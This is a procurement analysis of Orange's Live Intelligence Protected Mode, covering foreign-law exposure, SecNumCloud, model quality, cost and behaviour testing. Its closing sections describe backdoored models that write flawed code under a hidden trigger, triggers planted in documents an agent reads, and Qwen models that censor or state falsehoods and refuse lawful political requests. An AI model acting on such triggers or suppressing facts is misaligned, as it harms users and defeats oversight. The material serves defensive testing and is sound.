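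In the third case, a model developed by an American company runs on French machines. OpenAI is fully subject to American courts, but it never receives the questions that customers send to Orange's copy of its open-weight model. The Act's wording leaves little doubt that OpenAI therefore has no possession, custody or control of the customer's text, so an order to OpenAI would not produce any of it.

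That conclusion holds only if the developer has no connection to the machine. A support contract with remote access, or software that reports usage back to the developer, would change it. So would a Google model that turned out to be Gemini, running on hardware Google manages, rather than the open-weight Gemma. For confidentiality, the developer's nationality matters far less than whether it has such a connection.

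### Qwen and Chinese law

Customers may be more surprised that Orange includes a Chinese model, Qwen, in its Protected Mode than that it leaves out Claude, but the same test applies to Qwen.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty reaches. The Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued in a 2018 opinion for the equipment maker Huawei that Chinese law did not allow the authorities to make the company plant backdoors or spy on customers, and did not extend to its subsidiaries abroad. In 2019 the Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling read the duty as covering all Chinese organisations and citizens, possibly including those outside China, with no clear limit on what the state could ask of them.

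Suppose the Swedish reading is right and Alibaba would have to hand over whatever it had. If a customer used Qwen through Alibaba's own cloud, Alibaba would have the customer's questions. If Orange runs downloaded Qwen weights in France, Alibaba has nothing to give. So far as access to data is concerned, Qwen and an open-weight OpenAI model are in the same position in Protected Mode, and a customer who accepts one has no legal reason to refuse the other. (What a developer may have built into the weights before publishing them is a separate worry, and a customer has to test the model to address it.)

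### Who has verified the answers

Most of the assurances about Live Intelligence come from within the Orange group. When Orange Business added agents to Live Intelligence, it said that Orange Cyberdefense audits the platform. Orange Cyberdefense is a large and experienced security company, but Orange owns it, so customers can't treat its audit as independent.

Some outside checks cover the underlying cloud. According to Orange Business' *Working in a trusted environment*, Cloud Avenue holds three international certificates: ISO 27001 for how an organisation manages information security, ISO 27017 for security controls in cloud services, and ISO 27018 for personal data in public clouds. An outside auditor must approve each one. The certificates show that Orange manages the cloud in an orderly way, but they have no bearing on whether a foreign court could compel Orange to hand over data.

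SecNumCloud is the official French test that does deal with foreign law. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, awards it to individual cloud services. The first version that providers could apply for dates from December 2016. The current version, 3.2, is set out in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022).

ANSSI examines the provider, its staff and the way it runs the service, and expects the service to withstand the most common cyberattacks. *SecNumCloud* (2024), by the French cloud company NumSpot, lists the areas covered, including who can access what, how the provider protects data, how it keeps the service running after a failure, and the physical security of its buildings. Another qualified provider, Wimi (2026), counts more than 360 requirements. Independent evaluation centres carry out the audits, and ANSSI decides on qualification. The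 French government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the contract must also let customers take all their data back when they leave.

Version 3.2 added section 19.6, on protection from non-European law. To qualify, a provider must have its head office and main establishment in the EU. A single non-European shareholder may hold no more than 24 per cent of the capital or voting rights, and all non-European shareholders together no more than 39 per cent. The provider may buy technology or services from a non-European company, but that company must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data.

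These rules concern who owns and operates a service, and they allow foreign technology. Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini set up a joint company, Bleu, to sell Microsoft's services from a French-run environment. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* reported that Bleu was also seeking qualification. Running an American or Chinese model on French machines would therefore not rule out a qualification for Protected Mode.

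SecNumCloud's rules allow a European provider to do business in America. OVHcloud, which has an American subsidiary, announced a further SecNumCloud qualification in September (OVHcloud, 2026). The ownership limits stop a foreign parent company from giving orders, but they can't stop a foreign judge from trying to claim jurisdiction over a French company because of its sales abroad. "Immune" is therefore a little too strong a word, even for a qualified service.

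### Who must use a qualified service

For some French public bodies this is a legal duty. Article 31 of the 2024 digital security law usually called the SREN law covers particularly sensitive data that the State, its operators and certain public partnerships place with a private cloud provider. It took effect in practice only with a decree of 14 April 2026. The evaluation centre LSTI explains in *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* that the decree makes SecNumCloud enforceable for hosting such data. ABC Bourse reports in *Orange Business obtient une seconde qualification SecNumCloud* (2026) that an order of 12 August 2026 then approved version 3.2 of the standard for this purpose.

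Not every government document counts as particularly sensitive. A legal article on Mondaq gives the example of data whose exposure could endanger people's health or lives. It adds that the duty goes further than France's separate certification for hosting health data.

A ministry with data of this kind could not lawfully put it into Protected Mode as it stood in November 2026 without an exemption. Article 31 places no such restriction on a private manufacturer, though a public client may impose one by contract. The article does not currently cover local authorities, which Orange also seeks as customers, but Parliament has considered extending it. According to a report to the Assemblée nationale, the first version of a bill before the Senate would have reserved the data of all public buyers for French or European providers, but the Senate's law committee replaced that with a more limited extension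 of Article 31.

### Why Orange's qualified clouds don't cover Protected Mode

Orange Business already has two SecNumCloud qualifications, so a customer might assume that Protected Mode shares in them. It doesn't, as Orange told Constantin.

The first qualification, from July 2025, covers Cloud Avenue SecNum, which Orange Business runs with French teams in a data centre in Grenoble. The second, from October 2026, covers Cloud Avenue SecNum Dynamic. Le Monde Informatique's *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud* describes it as a service for critical applications, with dedicated, physically separate machines for each customer. It can run in two data centres, in Val-de-Reuil and Chartres, so that the service can continue if one fails. It also has graphics processors for training and running AI models.

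Both are infrastructure services, in which Orange supplies computing power, storage and networks, and the customer installs its own software. ANSSI qualified those environments, and a qualification covers only the service that ANSSI examined. Protected Mode uses Cloud Avenue, but the shared name doesn't show that it runs in either of the qualified environments, and Orange hasn't said that it does.

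Moving Protected Mode into SecNum Dynamic would solve only part of the problem, because the qualification would cover the building, the servers and the basic cloud functions but not the Live Intelligence software. That software stores conversations, controls which files each employee can open and connects agents to other systems. A flaw in it could expose one customer's documents to another even if the servers were secure. The support team in Mauritius, if it still has access, would also get in through it.

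Software can get its own qualification. Wimi, a French maker of teamwork tools, obtained one for its online service in May 2026. Orange could seek the same for Live Intelligence. ANSSI has already accepted Orange Business as a provider for two other services, which suggests that ownership is unlikely to be the obstacle. Orange has not announced an application or a date.

Orange makes a stronger legal claim for Live Collaboration, its suite of email, video and document tools. Orange Business describes the suite's data as "shielded from extraterritorial legislation". That claim rests on the suite's qualified infrastructure, Cloud Avenue SecNum, and on its software, which comes entirely from European vendors. Protected Mode doesn't have the qualification, and three of its five model developers are American or Chinese, so a customer can't assume it offers the same protection.

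### Local hosting or certified immunity

Orange's practical argument for local hosting is that customers want to know where their data are and whom to call, and it can tell them. Iacopo Poli, the chief technology officer of LightOn, said in an Orange Business article that clients first ask where their data will be stored. He replies that Cloud Avenue is in France with Orange Business, and "the discussion ends there!" Orange presents Protected Mode as one of several options and lets customers decide which projects need the extra control over processing. On this view, a company removes most of its risk by moving its staff from unapproved online tools to a French operator, which it can do today with a choice of models.

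Supporters of certified immunity from foreign law argue that customers need a certificate because they can't inspect Orange's servers or test its legal position in an American court, and shouldn't have to take the seller's word for either. According to a parliamentary report to the Assemblée nationale, French policy rests on the principle that the State's sensitive data belong with providers that guarantee both a high level of security and protection from extraterritorial law. The French government has also applied this principle to American hosts in Europe. It told the Assemblée nationale that any AWS offer would have to meet version 3.2 of SecNumCloud in full to qualify, including the part on foreign law, and that France didn't recognise Germany's cloud security catalogue, C5, as equivalent.

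Software companies have objected to this from the start. In 2021 BSA, a trade group whose members include large American firms, told ANSSI that the draft rules on location and foreign law could prevent customers from choosing the provider with the best cybersecurity. The objection is somewhat persuasive for AI, where the strongest models are often closed and run on American clouds. It is less persuasive for Protected Mode, whose operator is French and whose models Orange can run without their developers.

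Orange's offer is probably enough for most private companies' ordinary confidential work, provided the current contract confirms the storage periods and limits access from abroad. A company that could suffer serious harm from a foreign court order, such as a defence supplier or a firm in a dispute with an American competitor, has good reason to wait for a qualification or to use a service that has one.

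## How to compare the models on quality and cost

An organisation that works only in Protected Mode gives up the strongest models, from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. The models Orange can run without their developers' involvement score well below the best closed ones on general tests. A weaker model may be good enough to summarise a meeting or find a clause in a contract, but a company can find out only by trying the models on its own work. The time employees spend checking answers can cost far more than the answers themselves, so price matters less than it seems.

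### How far behind the open-weight models are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. MEO Advisors reproduced the index's June 2026 list, which scores open-weight models from four of the five Protected Mode developers on the same scale as closed models.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score, June 2026 |
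|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 60.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Closed | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Alibaba | Open | 41.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | Closed | 41.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | Open | 39.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | Open | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 33.3 |

The best of these open-weight models scored 20 points below Claude Opus 4.8, and gpt-oss-120b scored 28 points below it. But Qwen3.5 122B matched GPT-5 Mini, a closed model that Orange offered on Live Intelligence in February. An employee who mostly used the platform's cheaper models might not notice a difference.

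LightOn is harder to rank. Its model in the earlier sovereign version, Alfred, is based on a 2024 Meta model, so it probably scores lower than newer models on general tests. A customer should test it on document search, which is what Orange used it for.

The gap had narrowed by August, at least for Qwen. Willison (2026), a software developer, reported that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5 led the index that month with 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, so it would fit on a single data-centre chip. A customer who gets this model under the "Qwen" label gives up much less quality than one who gets gpt-oss-120b under the "OpenAI" label.

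In late October Artificial Analysis switched to version 5 of the index, which uses much harder tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*. Mistral Large 4 scored 26, according to Raschka's (2026) gallery of language model designs. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 39 in June but 5 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析*. Its score fell because the tests changed, so a customer should compare scores only within one version of the index.

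The new version gives equal weight to four categories. Raschka worked out Mistral Large 4's result in each.

| Category | What the tests involve | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Producing reports from large collections of business files, updating records across simulated office apps, answering questions about long PDFs | 40.6 |
| Coding | Changing open-source software, completing tasks by typing commands | 18.9 |
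| Science | Scientific computing and research-level physics | 13.0 |
| General | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers, and very hard expert questions | 31.7 |

Half the total therefore comes from coding and science, which a purchasing department hardly needs. The knowledge-work score is a better guide to office use, and it is where Mistral Large 4 does best.

### The gap in months

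Researchers also measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open one. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into its own scale and found an average lag of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it.

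The lag is longer for some skills. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, and at about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

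These figures make Protected Mode look better than it is, because they describe the best open-weight models from any developer. Most of those models come from Chinese companies missing from Orange's line-up, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. On Epoch AI's scale, open models trail closed ones by 8 points on average, but gpt-oss-120b is about 17 points below GPT-5.5. The rough estimate for gpt-oss-120b is 140.8, with a plausible range from 135 to 148. That is close to the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A customer using gpt-oss-120b in November 2026 was probably working with a model more than a year behind the best closed ones.

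Orange may not run each developer's newest or largest model, since a larger model needs more chips for every copy. A cautious host might choose models like those on Université de Strasbourg's *Portail IA* (2026), which in July 2026 included gpt-oss 120B, a Mistral Small with 119 billion parameters, a Qwen3 with 35 billion and a Gemma with 31 billion. All four are small or mid-size, and they come from four of the developers that Orange uses.

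The host's input limit matters too. Strasbourg accepted at most 96,000 tokens for its Mistral Small. The developer's Mistral Small 4, which has the same number of parameters, can handle 256,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4*. A customer with long documents should ask Orange for the input limit as well as the model's name.

### Why general scores may not predict office work

The Intelligence Index uses mainly English tests. Artificial Analysis tests French separately, with about 400 four-option multiple-choice questions. A model can do well on these questions and still write a clumsy letter to a supplier or miss the legal sense of a French term. This is a particular concern with gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained mostly on English text.

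The index's test on long PDFs has 100 tasks averaging about 46 pages each, slightly more than the purchasing employee's supplier contract, and every model receives the full text. Live Intelligence can instead search the contract and give the model only the passages it finds. If the search misses the termination clause, even the best model can't quote it. A customer therefore has to test the search and the model together, inside the platform.

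Search can also help a weaker model. In April, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched two settings of GPT-5 on the index but were much weaker at recalling facts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Poor recall does less harm when the platform supplies the facts from the company's own files than when an employee asks a general question about, say, tax law, which the model may answer with an invention. On a test that penalises wrong answers, three leading open-weight models scored between −10 and +6 in April, while the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between +20 and +33 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

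Agent tests come closer to real work, but they use simulated companies. One has 657 tasks in imitations of apps such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. A model gets no credit for a task if it does something it was supposed to avoid, which is a sensible rule for an agent that can edit records. But an agent on Live Intelligence uses different connectors, instructions and permissions, and any of them can make it fail.

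Models with equal scores can also differ in everyday use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, especially for people who often give them new kinds of problems. This is one observer's judgement and is hard to measure, but it is a good reason to include unusual requests in a trial.

### How to run a trial

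Orange's researchers have compared models on the company's data. Charlet and Damnati (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs on Orange Data and use-cases*, described a set of about 700 prompts, 90 per cent of which came from employees' actual use of an internal assistant. The prompts were realistic but too easy to show how strong the reasoning models were. Most everyday requests are also easy, which suggests that a cheap model can handle many of them. To find out where a better model is worth paying for, a company has to include its hardest cases in the test.

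The company should collect tasks from the people who will use the platform, in the language they work in and with the scanned pages and messy spreadsheets they work from. It should write down what counts as an acceptable answer before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to adjust the standard afterwards to suit a favourite model. For the supplier contract, the rule might be that the answer gives the correct notice period, cites the clause and adds no condition that isn't in the contract.

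Charlet and Damnati's scheme for marking summaries of customer calls distinguishes a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount, from a statement with no basis in the conversation. A company may want to reject both but record them separately, because a wrong date may be easy to catch, while an invented promise to a customer could be expensive.

The person marking the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them, so someone else can remove the names and shuffle the order. Orange's researchers also built a voting page where colleagues see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A rating system like the one used in chess turns the votes into a ranking. Voting is quick and works well for style, but it doesn't show whether either answer was good enough to use, so a company choosing which model to buy also needs the pass-or-fail rule.

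It helps to have two people mark the same answers. In Orange's 2024 trial of six models on 100 call transcripts, two professional annotators both marked 80 of the transcripts. If two markers often disagree, the marking rule is probably too vague, and the company should rewrite it before drawing conclusions about the models. Orange also had GPT-4o-mini score answers from 0 to 5. An automatic marker like this can cheaply weed out the weakest models, but people should choose among the remaining ones.

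A company can't reliably distinguish similar models with a small trial. If a model passes 14 of 20 tasks, its acceptance rate is 70 per cent, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. With 100 tasks, the margin is about 9 points. A company needs about 120 tasks per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between acceptance rates of 70 and 85 per cent. It needs about 900 for the same chance of detecting a difference between 80 and 85 per cent. If the difference is that small, it might as well choose the cheaper model.

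Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because the company can ignore the tasks that both pass or both fail. Suppose that in a trial of 120 tasks, model B passes 26 that model A fails, and A passes 8 that B fails. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, so the company can be fairly confident that B is better at this work.

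Comparing the other models with Claude requires Open Mode, which would send the test documents outside Orange's machines. The company should use documents it is willing to send out, or replace the names and figures first. It should also record the exact version of each model.

Customers may have time to compare the models before the cancellation period ends. Under the March 2026 terms, which predate Protected Mode, a customer could cancel during the first three months and pay only for the months already started. The minimum order was ten licences.

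### What the licence covers

Constantin reported that portal licences include Protected Mode. That is an improvement on the earlier sovereign form, which cost extra. But Protected Mode could still have usage limits.

In March, Orange Business gave each customer a monthly credit averaging 3,000 units per user, which administrators could divide as they liked. An occasional user might get 1,000 units and a heavy user 5,000. The licence also included 500 megabytes of shared document storage for each of the first 200 users. Customers paid extra for more credit, more storage, a link to their own login system, or a connector to SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Orange Business quoted each customer a price for the SharePoint connector.

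The number of units a question used depended on its length, the length of the answer and the model. Orange Business' *Appendix to the Service Description Live Intelligence* (2026) gave the rates for February. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to an invented but ordinary question with 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

| Model | Units per 1,000 tokens in | Units per 1,000 tokens out | Units for the question | Questions per 3,000 units |
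|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.8 | about 3,900 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.35 | 2.74 | 2.8 | about 1,080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 3.42 | 3.4 | about 885 |
| GPT-5 | 1.72 | 13.71 | 13.7 | about 220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.11 | 20.57 | 26.7 | about 110 |
| o3 | 13.71 | 54.86 | 82.3 | about 36 |

An employee's credit covered about five such questions to Claude every working day, or 35 times as many to Mistral Small. Web search, where available, added 14 units to a question, which was more than GPT-5 used to answer this one.

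Garnier told Fierce Network that Orange's own employees need a compelling reason to use Claude because its cost concerned the chief financial officer. He called Claude "very expensive" but gave no figures. The February rates partly support him. Claude used about twice as many units as GPT-5, but OpenAI's o3 used three times as many as Claude. A customer could set a similar rule, since the March terms let administrators switch models on or off for the whole organisation, a department or one person.

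Those rates applied to the main platform. The sovereign version counted requests instead, regardless of length, and allowed no more than 2.5 per cent of the month's total during peak hours, so a customer with 10,000 requests a month could make only 250 of them at peak times. Such a limit makes sense for a host that has a fixed number of chips and can't add more when demand rises. If Protected Mode has a similar limit, a company that wants to process thousands of invoices will have to run them at night. The company should ask whether Protected Mode draws on the same credit as Open Mode, and what happens when the credit runs out.

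Agents use up credit much faster than questions do, because each step usually sends the model everything that happened before it. Suppose an agent starts with 4,000 tokens and takes ten steps, adding 1,000 tokens to its record at each one. The last step sends 13,000 tokens, but the ten steps together send 85,000. If the agent also writes 300 tokens a step, the task uses about 410 units with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the February rates, so 3,000 units would cover only seven such tasks. With Mistral Small, the same task uses about 13 units.

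Companies that build agents in Studio would need to ask about Studio's charges separately, because Constantin reported on Portal licences. Orange says the platform shows agents' usage and cost in real time. A pilot with a few agents would therefore give a company measured costs to budget with.

### What an accepted answer costs

A model's price is a poor guide to its full cost unless a company also counts the answers it has to throw away and the time it spends finding them. Artificial Analysis measures part of that cost by dividing what it spends on running the index by the number of tasks. It found that Mistral Medium 3.5 cost $1.04 a task and scored 5, while Mistral Small 4 cost $0.04 and scored 4. On those tests, Medium cost 26 times as much for one more point. The difference in quality could be much larger or disappear on a company's own tasks, so the trial has to come first.

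An example with invented figures shows how to use the result. Model A costs €0.02 an attempt, and the company accepts 70 per cent of its answers. Model B costs €0.30, and the company accepts 85 per cent. An employee whose time costs €40 an hour spends five minutes checking each answer, or €3.33. If she repeats a failed attempt until she gets an answer she can accept, the average cost is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of answers accepted.

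For A that is (0.02 + 3.33) ÷ 0.70, or about €4.79. For B it is (0.30 + 3.33) ÷ 0.85, or about €4.27. B costs fifteen times as much to run per attempt but less per good answer, because the employee has fewer bad answers to read.

If software can check the answers for free, for instance by comparing an invoice total with the sum of its lines, A becomes the cheaper model, at about €0.03 per accepted answer compared with about €0.35 for B. With these acceptance rates, the two models cost the same when a check costs €1.29, or just under two minutes of the employee's time. A company should therefore pay for the better model where people have to read the answers carefully, and use the cheaper one where software can check them.

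The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often wrong because a model that misread a badly scanned contract will probably misread it again. If the employee gives up after one failure and does the job herself, which takes half an hour and costs €20, model A costs 0.02 + 3.33 + 0.30 × 20, or €9.35 per task, and model B costs 0.30 + 3.33 + 0.15 × 20, or €6.63. B, the better model, is then €2.72 cheaper per task, up from about 50 cents.

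Neither calculation includes the cost of a bad answer that the employee doesn't catch. If she overlooks an error in the notice period and the contract renews for another year, the loss could exceed everything the company saves by choosing the cheaper model.

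## How to check a downloaded model for security flaws and bias

Running a model in France doesn't change how it answers. Researchers who ran Qwen models on their own machines got false or evasive answers about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Qwen has done about as well as American and French models at writing secure code, but all of them often make security mistakes. A customer can test for both problems before relying on a model. No test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, so the customer also has to limit the damage a bad answer could do.

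### Three separate worries about a foreign model

People who object to "a Chinese model" or "an American model" often mean several risks at once. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) listed dependence, Communist Party ideology and security vulnerabilities together as results of adopting Chinese AI. A buyer should separate these risks because they need different remedies.

One worry is that the developer receives the customer's data. Local hosting prevents this, provided the developer has no connection to the machine.

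The developer may also have trained the model to behave in ways the customer wouldn't accept. Hosting the model locally doesn't remove that behaviour, because it is part of the weights Orange downloads.

The last is that the developer stops publishing new models or changes the licence. Orange's existing copy would keep working but fall behind newer models.

All three apply to OpenAI and Google as much as to Alibaba. The rest of this section is about model behaviour, a concern that Protected Mode doesn't address.

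### How Qwen answers politically sensitive questions

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the problem is in Qwen's weights. Two downloadable models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, each answered 90 questions ten times. The questions covered subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods, but sometimes they got the same facts right. Evidently, they had learned the facts and were later trained to suppress them.

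The researchers chose those questions from a set of 960 by keeping the ones Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would get a false answer.

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a Slovak institute that studies Asia, gives a better idea of a model's political bias. In April 2026 its author put 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to Qwen3.5-397B, once in English and once in Mandarin. On the ten most sensitive topics, the model gave Chinese government messaging instead of a proper answer about 14 per cent of the time in both languages. Questions about food, geography and education didn't cause this problem, except when they were about Taiwan. On Taiwan, 39 of the 40 English answers failed, including one about its national cuisine that began by declaring Taiwan an inalienable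 part of China.

CEIAS reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. It asked each question once and had Claude score the answers. Orange's copy of the same model could therefore do somewhat better or worse.

Whether a model refuses a request can depend more on the places named than on the help requested. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and made versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China and 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy. The models refused requests to organise people nearly twice as often as requests to express an opinion, and this held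 even for activity that supported the government.

One of the four was Qwen3.8 Max, but the published averages don't give its own rate. They also include requests that the provider's content filter blocked before the model could answer, and a copy on Orange's machines wouldn't have that filter. Qwen2.5-7B, an older downloadable model, was paired separately with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and together they refused 37 per cent of the requests set in China and 22 per cent of the others.

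Results also differ between versions and languages. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by a Swedish government agency, found that Qwen2.5-7B would discuss the Tiananmen massacre but followed the official line on human rights in Tibet. A newer Qwen3 model refused questions that the older one had answered. Its English answers aggressively defended China's policy in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from human rights groups. The tests were small, with three attempts per question, but they are a good reason for a French company to test in French and not rely on English results.

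This matters little when an employee asks Qwen for the notice period in a contract, but it matters a great deal when the purchasing department asks whether a textile supplier in Xinjiang might use forced labour, or wants a summary of the political risks of buying chips from Taiwan. For that work, the company should choose another model or have someone check every answer against outside sources.

### Political tests of the other developers' models

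There is less evidence on the other open-weight models in Protected Mode. Liu and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss, Gemma or any Mistral model. Their American group consisted of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These models refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, so sensitivity to China isn't unique to models from Chinese developers, though it is much weaker in models from other developers.

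In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models almost 3,000 questions about companies' annual reports. Mistral 3 and the closed models from OpenAI and Google refused none. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max also refused none, although some of the reports mentioned Chinese leaders or the Hong Kong protests. Politics didn't get in the way of answering questions about revenue and cash flow, but this doesn't show that the models are politically neutral.

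American-trained models can be biased too. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found an internal pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. When they strengthened it, the model asserted American superiority. This may matter for LightOn's Alfred, since the version Orange used before Protected Mode derives from Llama 3.

A derived model can inherit the bias of the model it was built from. Colville and colleagues found Chinese government positions in the answers of a Japanese company's model based on Qwen2.5. Customers should therefore ask which LightOn model they are getting and which model it was built from.

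### How often the models write insecure code

Researchers usually measure the security of the code a model writes by asking the model for many short programs and checking them for known kinds of flaw. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) covers several programming languages, and *The Language of Security* (2026) reports results for C, Java and Python separately. *CIPHER* (2026) covers cryptography, where a small mistake can make encryption useless. *Broken by Default* (2026) uses formal verification, or mathematical proof, to establish whether a flaw in a program is real.

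| Test | Model and developer | Programs with a security flaw |
|---|---|---|
| *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* | QwenCoder (Alibaba) | 27% |
| | Codestral (Mistral) | 28% |
| *The Language of Security*, 150 Python programs per model | Qwen (Alibaba) | 41% |
| | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 38% |
| *CIPHER*, 450 cryptography prompts per model | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B (Alibaba) | 56% |
| | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI, closed) | 70% |
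| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, closed) | 89% |
| *Broken by Default*, 50 prompts per model | Mistral Large (Mistral) | 66% |
| | GPT-4o (OpenAI, closed) | 66% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, closed) | 60% |

Security flaw rates are comparable only within one test, because tests use different tasks and methods of finding flaws. Even the ranking of programming languages changes between tests. The Qwen model in *The Language of Security* produced flaws in 41 per cent of its Python programs and about 1 per cent of its C programs, whereas *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* found that models write secure Python more easily than secure C.

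Within each test, Qwen does about as well as the alternatives or better. The three-point gap between Qwen and Phi-4 is well within the margin of error of about eight points either way for 150 programs. Qwen's lead over Claude in cryptography is too large to be due to chance, but the Qwen model in that test is a small coding model from an older generation, so a customer can't assume that the one in Protected Mode would repeat the result. The table has no figures for gpt-oss or Gemma.

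Telling a model to write secure code helps only a little. In *Broken by Default*, that instruction reduced the average share of flawed programs across five models from 65 to 61 per cent. Mistral Large improved most, from 66 to 54 per cent, but with 50 prompts that is a difference of six programs.

More specific guidance seems to work much better. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), four open models, including two sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma3-4B, produced safe code an average of 34 per cent of the time when the prompt only asked for it. Analysing the risks of each task first raised the average to 91 per cent. This suggests that the models contain more security knowledge than their code usually reflects, and that a company can gain more from improving its coding process than from swapping Qwen for Mistral. The company should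 scan and review the code whichever model wrote it.

### Why a hidden behaviour can pass ordinary tests

A test can reveal a behaviour only if it includes whatever triggers that behaviour, such as the place names in Liu and colleagues' study. A tester who asked for help with petitions only in Washington and Atlanta would have seen the four Chinese models agree about three times in four, but would not have learned how they treated the same request for Beijing or Shanghai.

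A company can also miss a behaviour if it counts only refusals. When the researchers repeated the requests in Chinese, the models often sent the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help without refusing. Such answers made up 23 per cent of the total in Chinese and 2 per cent in English.

Testing a Chinese model with obvious triggers, such as Chinese place names, could miss a behaviour that a developer or attacker has hidden behind a trigger nobody would guess. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour.

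If a trigger occurs by accident in one of every million requests, a trial of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. A company whose employees send 10,000 requests a day would encounter it about once every hundred days. An attacker who knows the trigger could put it in a document that the company's agent will read.

Larger trials help find ordinary faults. If a model handles 300 randomly chosen requests without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent. That holds only for requests like those tested.

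The Qwen studies tested for political censorship. They reported no planted security trigger, but they weren't designed to find one. CEIAS also mentions a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, was more likely to write severely flawed code when the prompt said the code was for use in Tibet. This isn't evidence about Qwen, which has a different developer and training, but a customer can run the same comparison on Qwen or gpt-oss by adding an irrelevant detail to half of its coding requests.

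Since testing can't rule out a trigger, a buyer has to assume that any model might occasionally misbehave. An agent that sorts mail shouldn't have permission to delete it or send files outside the company. A person should approve payments and changes to important records. These limits work whether the cause is a planted behaviour, a malicious document or an ordinary error, so they are more useful than guessing which developer is trustworthy.

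### What inspecting the weights can establish

Supporters of open-weight models argue that published weights are safer because anyone can examine them. They are right about the access, since a researcher with the weights can test a fixed copy as many times as she likes, without the developer watching or changing it. She can also record and alter the model's internal calculations, which outsiders can't do with Claude.

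Casademunt and colleagues have already used several methods to get more truthful answers from Qwen models. With its ordinary settings, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly gave 26 per cent of the relevant facts over ten attempts. After they trained it on examples of general honesty, none of them about China, it gave 73 per cent. They also asked the models to judge their own earlier answers as if another model had written them. On average, the models distinguished true answers from false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

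A host could use similar training to make Qwen more candid, although none of the methods eliminated all the false answers. The host would then have to repeat its other tests, because retraining can change a model in unintended ways.

Jiralerspong and Bricken fed the same text to two models, recorded the activity in a middle layer of each, and used a program to break that activity down into about 131,000 recurring patterns. The program reserved some patterns for each model alone, so the researchers could look for differences without knowing in advance what they were.

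Researchers found patterns in Qwen3-8B linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening one of these patterns turned censorship and pro-government answers on or off. They also found a pattern in gpt-oss-20b that controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

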